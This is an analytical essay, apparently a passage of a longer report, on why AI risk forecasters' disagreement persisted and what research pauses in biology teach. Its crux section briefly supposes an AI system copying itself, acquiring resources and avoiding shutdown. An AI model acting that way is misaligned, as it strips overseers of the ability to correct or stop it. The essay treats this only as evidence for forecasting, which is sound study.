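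For example, Clara and David both start with a 50% probability that an AI system is dangerous. Clara reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, and moves to 80%. David reads a different report, which is half as likely to appear if the system is dangerous, and moves to 33%. When Clara announces her figure, David can work back from their shared starting point and infer that her evidence is worth odds of 4 to 1. She can infer that his is worth 1 to 2. If the reports are independent, both of them multiply:

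1 × 4 × ½ = 2, which is odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%

They now agree, although neither has read the other's report. Real forecasters can also explain their reasons, which ought to make agreement easier still.

However, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, an article about groups in which any member can act alone, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. If David had started at 1% instead of 50%, the same two reports would leave him at about 2% and Clara at 67%, and neither would have made a mistake. The article also questions whether people can easily make their honest estimates common knowledge. An adviser who wants a ban may overstate her figure, and her colleagues may suspect that she has.

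People deliberating about AI risk can learn little from experience, which would normally correct a bad starting point. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction, as a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. That makes AI risk a hard test for deliberation, because participants have little except each other's arguments to correct them.

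### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on particular risks such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's forecasts and reasoning. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

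The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for long-run questions it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer they came. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments. On these questions, participants had a financial reason to understand and persuade their opponents, but not to change their own minds.

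The two groups' median forecasts for 2100 were far apart:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |

A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000. The experts in the AI rows specialize in AI.

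The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed these views during four months of discussion, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing weak evidence about the future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will ever embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

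That evidence also has an innocent explanation, since someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024.

The format may also have been at fault. In comments under the announcement, one participant doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex topics, and another said that feedback from a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates usually took more than a week. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

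### Eighty hours of argument

The institute's second project dealt with several of these complaints. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were concerned that it might. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, had suggested the concerned participants, as had members of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

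The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this small shift may have had little to do with the arguments, since many participants said the project did not cause the change in their views. The institute had also picked people for their strongly opposed views, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.

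Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not seem to be the main reason they still disagreed. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of deliberation would have brought agreement. Nobody has tried it, but if the sceptics had kept moving at the same rate, their estimate would have reached only about 0.35% after 1,000 hours.

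Other adversarial collaborations have been somewhat better at changing beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Such scholars typically run an experiment together, so they soon have new results to discuss, whereas the AI forecasters had only arguments about events decades away.

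### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger issue. The participants looked for cruxes that would have an answer by 2030 and estimated how each possible answer would change their forecast for 2100.

One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said such a finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

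A consistent forecaster can't expect her forecast to rise on average, because she would already have raised it. Her possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must average out to her present one. If *x* is the sceptics' forecast after a negative answer, then

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%, so *x* ≈ 0.09%

By their own estimates, the sceptics would therefore end up at about 0.09% in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case they would move 0.9 percentage points towards the concerned group, less than a twentieth of the gap. The concerned participants would worry less if years passed without such a finding, but they would presumably worry more if it came, and the groups could then end up further apart than before.

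This is roughly why the best cruxes were expected to narrow the disagreement so little. The median pair of participants, one from each group, had forecasts 22.7 points apart, and the institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would narrow that gap by about 1.2 points on average, or 5%.

Measuring the change in percentage points understates how much the sceptics changed their minds, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% closes little of the gap between the two sides but makes the expected loss ten times as large.

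The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. In many cases, an answer that mattered a great deal to one group would not have changed the other's view. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, did not seem to be strong cruxes for either group.

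### Which side forecast better

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that occurred:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
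| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Together, the four results favour the experts as judges of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios between the columns gives a figure of about 65 to 1 in their favour, but this assumes that the results are independent. The true figure must be much lower, because the results are far from independent. All four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected.

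Superforecasters and experts did worse on climate technology. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon dioxide captured from the air than the world achieved by 2024, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, a typical gain from averaging, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

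Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. A minister who hoped to settle the dispute by listening to the forecasters with the best short-term records would find them on both sides.

These results also do not isolate the effect of discussion. In 2023 the institute said it would explore the value of the exchanges in future work. In its 2025 summary it compared groups of people and ways of combining their forecasts, but did not report whether forecasts became more accurate from one stage to the next. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because all the participants went through the same stages.

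### Argument and events

Some forecasters have since revised their views of AI far more sharply, after seeing what it could do. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts of when AI will take over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

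Then in November METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, after working inside the company for three months. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

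All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The group said METR's report was the biggest reason for the revision.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He attributes the change to debating people about the question and to watching AI progress in fields where a computer can check the answers. In mathematics, for example, AI had recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

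Patel's case suggests that argument and events can together change a forecast. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls arguing for a year and a half that AI models' limited ability to learn made them less productive. He must have heard the opposing case many times, but he changed his forecast in the three months when the results in mathematics were arriving. The debates may have helped him see what those results implied for AI research.

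Others have seen the same events and changed their forecasts less. Later that month Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median date for full automation is still 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil traced the difference to one question, whether AI systems could keep improving themselves very rapidly with a fixed supply of computing power and data. He thought there was too little evidence to be confident that they could.

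These cases are weaker evidence against deliberation than they look. People who change their minds are more likely to publish an essay about it than people who don't. The AI Futures Project moved further in a direction it already leaned, and a sharp revision can also be a mistake. Most importantly, these forecasts are about when AI will reach certain abilities, whereas the 2023 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The sceptics among them had not treated faster progress as a strong reason to change their minds.

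### Why the gap persisted

Much of the disagreement comes from different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is in general.

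The concerned group was also readier to trust arguments with several steps. Small differences at each step can produce a huge difference at the end. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it have happened, gets

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

and someone who gives each a 30% chance gets

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

That is a seventyfold gap between two people who might each find the other's view of any single step fairly reasonable.

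The two groups may also disagree about whether survival or catastrophe requires a chain of events. The concerned group's first argument was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. If it requires five things and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only about 33%. A reader commenting on the institute's summary said the sceptics left this argument out when they stated the concerned group's case. If so, the two groups understood each other less fully than the institute believed, on a point that could matter a great deal.

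These assumptions may have survived so much discussion because the two sides had too little shared evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave largely similar forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides expect much the same events over the next few years, those events can't show which of them is right.

More evidence would not necessarily bring the two groups' estimates closer together quickly, though. Suppose both groups saw a result that they considered ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. Someone who had put the risk at 0.1% would move to about 1%, while someone who had put it at 25% would move to about 77%. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap between them in percentage points would have roughly tripled.

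The role of group loyalty is harder to judge. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Superforecasters are also a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect motivated reasoning, if people want their friends' approval before changing their views, but it could equally be sensible, since a well-informed colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something.

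Neither project's results can separate these two explanations. Most usernames in the tournament were anonymous, which should have reduced any pressure to stay loyal, yet views still hardly moved. This is a weak reason to doubt that loyalty was the main cause. The explanation based on starting assumptions has better support, because participants described those assumptions openly and they fit the pattern of forecasts across different risks.

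The figures may also be less reliable than they look. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the estimates about a millionfold. One of the institute's employees thought the effect was probably smaller among experts, who had already considered the question, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. But nobody has measured it in either group, and some of the gap between 0.1% and 25% could reflect how people turn a vague sense that something is unlikely into a number.

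### What the arguments achieved

The participants in the 2023 project did not settle their disagreement, but they learned more precisely what it was about. Both groups expected AI to surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

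Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which is not obvious from the forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. Researchers can also analyze a dispute without involving its participants. *Why They Disagree* breaks down the arguments of AI pessimists and optimists on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, and notes that such divisions persist even though both sides want AI to benefit humanity.

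People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. The institute asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even Erdil's lower probability was high enough that society needed a serious plan.

This kind of agreement may not extend to expensive policies. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should be willing to pay about 167 times as much for the policy as someone who puts it at 0.12%, if they consider the loss equally bad. Both might support more safety research, which is cheap, but they would probably disagree about a long halt to AI development.

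The cruxes may be the most useful result. The sceptics said in advance that evidence of AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown would make them ten times as worried. Most of the project's questions will have answers by 2030. If an evaluator reports such evidence, officials can ask the sceptics whether they have raised their estimate to 1%, as they said they would.

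## What happened when scientists paused risky research to deliberate

Biologists have several times tried to stop risky research before deliberating about it, whereas the forecasters argued about AI while companies kept developing it. A research pause is an interim safeguard that delays the research's possible benefits as well as its possible harms. Scientists and governments have used or proposed pauses for recombinant DNA, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, the editing of human embryos, and mirror life.

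### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. As *Trust in Science* explains, nobody knew how these combinations would behave. Researchers worried most about genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about DNA from viruses that can cause cancer.

The first discussions were informal. When the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg gave a lecture in Sicily in 1971 about his research, about eighty people stayed up until midnight, drinking beer and arguing about the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. In January 1973 a small group met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss the safety of work on tumour viruses. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes one participant, Francis Black of Yale, who thought researchers should accept some risk and warned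 that precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the effort to control cancer.

*A Controversy On Tape* describes how participants at another conference that year decided to make their concerns public. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, some of whom would otherwise have done the experiments, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked laboratories everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments and proposed an international meeting early the next year. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

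The four-day meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, with a few lawyers and journalists, according to Greenfieldboyce (2025), in *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*. They sorted experiments by estimated risk, without trying to settle whether recombinant DNA was safe, and matched each class to a level of containment, which could include using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments and let the rest go ahead. Their statement became the model for the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

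The NIH guidelines were strict at first. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make bacteria produce human insulin took its experiments to a high-security government laboratory in England because it had no suitable laboratory at home. By then, tests suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria could not cause an epidemic, and the NIH began to relax the rules at the end of that year. By the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed NIH approval.

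Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA. In hindsight, the first guidelines were too strict for most experiments. The people who wrote them could not have known this in 1976, but they wrote rules that officials could loosen. Most of the learning happened after the pause, while research continued under containment.

The NIH now plans to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce the requirements for low-risk research. The agency held six regional listening sessions before drafting it, so the public has had far more say than in 1975.

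### Admirers and critics of Asilomar

Admirers point out that the scientists acted before anything had gone wrong, gave up work they wanted to do, and produced rules that a government adopted within two years. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) rank the meeting's profound consequences alongside those of the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later.

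Others credit the local rules that followed. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, concludes that regulation around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry instead of hindering research. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspend their riskier experiments while a board of residents, few of them scientists, studied the danger. After questioning experts on both sides for months, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with a few safeguards beyond those the NIH required.

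The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, but it might have had one anyway because Harvard and MIT are there. The board's conclusion is more informative, because a group of outsiders who took longer than the scientists at Asilomar reached nearly the same answer. That is some evidence that the scientists had not just chosen the answer that suited them.

Critics object mainly to how narrowly the Asilomar meeting defined its question, and less to the answer it reached. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its specific rules. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), said that they excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, so that the meeting dealt with "the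 means, not the ends". Inf'OGM (2025) quotes a similar complaint that the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer made in 1975. The press was already discussing human genetic engineering widely by 1973, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes.

The narrow agenda probably made the meeting faster. Specialists can agree in four days about which bacteria to use, because they can check much of what they tell each other. They would not have agreed about whether to alter human embryos, and the pause might have collapsed if it had depended on their agreement. But others then needed to take up the wider questions, and they were slow to do so. A US presidential commission did not report on human genetic engineering until 1982, two years after the biotechnology company Genentech first sold shares to the public. People with an interest in the technology had become much more powerful by then,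 as Collingridge would have predicted.

The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to include more people. Michigan Public (2025) reports that about 300 attended, many of them early in their careers. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who has advised the US government on risky research, said he had come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones with a say. But GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) describes an open statement in which campaigners and academics questioned the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose. Discussions at the meeting led to 27 "entreaties" (Rice University, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*), which are not binding.

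### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new properties. Much of it is harmless, but some experiments make a disease-causing microbe spread more easily or do more damage. Supporters say these experiments help scientists prepare for pandemics, while opponents fear they could start one.

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers then voluntarily stopped such work. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Meanwhile, a government advisory board recommended that journals leave out some details of the experiments, then voted to allow full publication.

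The argument continued, partly because the two sides could not agree on the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani used records of accidental infections in high-security American laboratories, which came to about two for every 1,000 years of laboratory work. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have a chance of at least one infection of

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

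If one such infection in ten went on to start a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic would be about 2%. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that prominent virologists thought Lipsitch had misinterpreted the infection data and overstated the danger. Even if the true rate were a tenth as high, the chance of a pandemic would be about 0.2%, and the expected loss from a pandemic that killed 10 million people would be 20,000 lives. The dispute therefore depended as much on the benefits of the research as on its risks. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, one of the bird flu researchers, said the work had shown that countries should stockpile vaccines. Lipsitch doubted that such results were reliable, because a mutation can affect one strain of flu differently from another.

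In July 2014 Lipsitch helped gather about 20 people, mostly academics, who called for a formal assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, and hundreds signed a rival one that expressed confidence in existing safety standards. A series of accidents that summer may have been what changed policy. Dozens of staff at a government laboratory may have been exposed to anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in an NIH storage room. In October the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and some coronaviruses.

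The pause lasted 38 months, until December 2017. During that time, officials commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, the advisory board drafted recommendations, and the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held public meetings. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten resume. According to Undark, some of the stopped work turned out to be low-risk, and one virologist's laboratory had to suspend all its research on seasonal flu.

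A committee of the US health department, whose members remained anonymous, then reviewed the riskiest proposals one at a time. Critics told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that it worked largely in secret and ignored research that the government did not fund. It could also be so slow that the delay had the effect of a ban, which no one had to defend. One team applied for a grant in February 2022 to study mutations in the virus that causes Covid-19. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

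On 5 May 2025, the day before a stricter policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). His order also suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Reason (2025) noted in September that the deadline had passed without a new policy. The administration released one on 28 July 2026, nearly 15 months after the order (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

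The new policy fixes some of the earlier faults. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a single independent body reviews borderline proposals, publishes its members' names and should normally finish within 90 days. The government will not fund research in seven dangerous categories at all. But the boundaries are vague. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, as saying that officials could apply the policy in ways "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, objects that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it.

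The suspension has no fixed end date and continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, states that 40 projects remained suspended 16 months after the order. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. If most of those projects were as safe as their defenders say, the government's long deliberation has held up research that did not pose the risk it was meant to address.

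Nobody knows whether either pause prevented an accident. The 2014 pause did not settle the dispute. After three years of study, the two sides still did not agree on the probability of an accident, because accident records were sparse and the sides disagreed about how far those records applied. The dispute has become more bitter since some people began to suspect that Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

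### Gene-edited babies

If a scientist edits the genes of an early embryo, any child born from it can pass the changes on. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington on heritable editing. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, chaired it. After three days the organisers concluded that using the technique to create a child would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

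The organisers did not define that consensus, assign anyone to decide when society had reached it, or set a date for a decision. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies loosened the standard, concluding that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions.

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors have safer ways to prevent infection. He maintained that he had met the 2017 committee's criteria, but almost everyone else who had read them disagreed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 and confirmed that a third child had been born.

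Several American scientists had heard about the project beforehand. Some had advised He against it, but none had spoken out publicly, and the summits had not named anyone they could report it to.

The 2015 statement looks right today, since He's methods were crude and left the children with unintended genetic changes whose effects are unknown. It failed to protect them, but it may have discouraged other researchers, as no further births have come to light. In 2019, a group of scientists from seven countries asked for something firmer. They proposed that governments commit to a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then each decide whether to continue it. A third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being.

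Governments set the binding rules. In the same month as the first summit, the US Congress barred regulators from considering any trial that would create a gene-edited child. The ban is part of an annual spending law, and Congress has renewed it every year since. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021.

This pause held back little research or treatment because it was narrow. Scientists could still edit embryos in the laboratory in many countries, and they could still treat patients by editing cells that do not pass DNA to children. Britain approved the first such treatment, for two blood diseases, in 2023.

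Critics said of the summits, as they had of Asilomar, that scientists and ethicists focused more on when heritable editing would be safe enough than on whether anyone should want it. A separate summit in 2025 tried to start from the wider questions. In Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025), its organisers hoped to shape "not just what we do, but who benefits".

### Mirror life

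Mirror life, which would be made of mirror-image molecules, does not exist yet. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants.

CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists warned of this danger in *Science* in December 2024. Some had been working towards mirror cells and gave that work up. According to slides from the National Academies, the group advised that nobody should create mirror bacteria given current understanding, but that research on single mirror molecules, which could make useful medicines, should continue. The group described its recommendations as a starting point for discussion.

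Much discussion followed, including conferences at Asilomar and in Paris, Manchester and Geneva. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that signatories at the Asilomar anniversary opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium. In 2026 an American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly called for national and international rules, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

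For 19 months nobody turned the warning into a binding rule. The first substantial rule was a footnote in the American policy of July 2026, which lists creating mirror organisms among the research the government will not fund. It does not cover research funded privately or by other countries. Huxiu (虎嗅网) notes that no government has banned the work by law and that some scientists think a ban would be premature. A biosecurity expert told The Biologist he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium at once.

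The slowness of deliberation matters less for mirror life than it did in the other cases, because nobody can create mirror life yet. This makes it a good example of deliberating while a danger is still hypothetical, but it would stop being one if scientists developed the necessary methods while the meetings continued.

The meetings that reached this agreement may also be less independent of one another than they appear. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works to reduce the risk, asked the US National Academies to hold the workshop summarised in their proceedings. It also helped to pay for the workshop described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, and provides the secretariat for a Carnegie Endowment policy group. There is no sign that the fund has dictated the meetings' conclusions, but participants who have all read the same technical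 report may share its mistakes.

### Why famous cases cannot show that pausing works

The absence of a disaster after the recombinant DNA pause is weak evidence that the pause worked. The research turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so there would probably have been no disaster without a pause.

To measure the effect of a pause, researchers would need to compare paused technologies with similar ones that nobody paused. The nearest example of an unpaused technology may be in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In 1972 the journal of the American Medical Association called for a moratorium on attempts to use it in people. British researchers carried on, the first baby was born in 1978, and millions of healthy children have followed. That good outcome is weak evidence about pathogens or AI, because a failed attempt at IVF can't spread.

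People also remember some pauses better than others. Suppose that half of all pauses succeed, and that historians write about 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. The share of successes in the history books would be

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%

The 2018 births are famous because a pause failed, so the bias could be in the opposite direction. Nobody has a full list of research pauses that would let us check.

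The cases are also not independent of one another. Organisers of the later meetings copied Asilomar, and one of them, David Baltimore, had been there. If copying a famous model helped or harmed the later meetings, they would repeat the same effect instead of testing it afresh. There are also too few cases to separate the effect of deliberating from that of money, politics or the danger itself. The 1974 pause was voluntary, short, early and limited to a few experiments, and any of these features could explain why scientists kept to it.

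### What a pause seems to need, and how AI differs

What the cases can do is show ways in which a pause may break down, which requires less evidence than showing that pauses work. Three conditions stand out:

| Pause | Who could break it | How others would find out | Date for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of specialist laboratories | Colleagues, funders and journals | Early 1975, met |
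| Pathogen funding, 2014 | Laboratories with other funding, which it did not cover | Grant records, for federal funding only | None; lasted 38 months |
| Pathogen funding, 2025 | The same | The same | 120 days, missed by almost 11 months |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | A colleague's report, or a birth | None |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Nobody yet | Publications and grant records, so far | None |

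A pause is easier to keep when few people can break it. If each laboratory independently has a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% for ten laboratories and 37% for a hundred. Imperiale told Michigan Public that a "very tiny number of people" did this kind of work in 1975, and that cheap tools have since made it hard to imagine such a meeting succeeding again.

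A pause looks easier to arrange in advanced AI because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but those companies have far more to lose. A biologist who paused in 1974 risked a few months' delay and perhaps losing priority to a rival, while an AI company might lose customers and investors. During a pause, other developers could also keep improving models whose weights are already public. AI researchers met at Asilomar in January 2017 and endorsed 23 principles, but no company stopped any work.

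Compliance also has to be visible, or those who keep to the pause will suspect that others are cheating. The government could see whether it was funding pathogen research, but officials still had to judge which projects the pause covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that NIH staff approved a project in 2016 based on assumptions about its safety. The group campaigns for tighter control and its reading of the emails is hostile, but someone will always have to make such decisions when a pause has an unclear boundary.

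Outsiders can see a large AI data centre but not what its computers are doing. A company could stop releasing models and keep using better ones internally. METR's three months inside Anthropic showed that evaluators can examine such work when a company lets them in. A pause would need that access at every leading company, including unwilling ones.

A deadline gives people a reason to finish deliberating. The organisers of Asilomar had one and met it. The deadline in the 2025 order did little good, because the suspension continued when officials missed it, and the scientists harmed by the delay could not make them hurry. A deadline matters less for mirror life, where waiting has done almost no harm so far. It would matter a great deal for AI, because a long pause would delay valuable uses and give companies a growing reason to break it.

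People also need to learn something by that date. In the 1970s, researchers could test whether laboratory bacteria survived in the human gut, and the answer let officials relax the rules. AI researchers can test existing models during a pause, but the forecasters who disagreed most about AI catastrophe expected much the same results over the next few years. Anyone who wants to pause AI should therefore say beforehand which tests researchers would run and which results would justify starting again.

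## How AI policy bodies deliberate and whether they are fast enough

While deciding how to regulate AI, governments have mostly let companies keep developing it, so the technology changes during the deliberation. Bengio and colleagues call the result an evidence dilemma, because AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

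Waiting for evidence is less useful here than people usually argue, because the evidence goes out of date. Suppose officials hear that a new model may help novices grow a dangerous virus, and they order a laboratory trial that takes a year. By the time the results arrive, the developer may have replaced the model twice, leaving the officials with detailed evidence about a system that few people still use.

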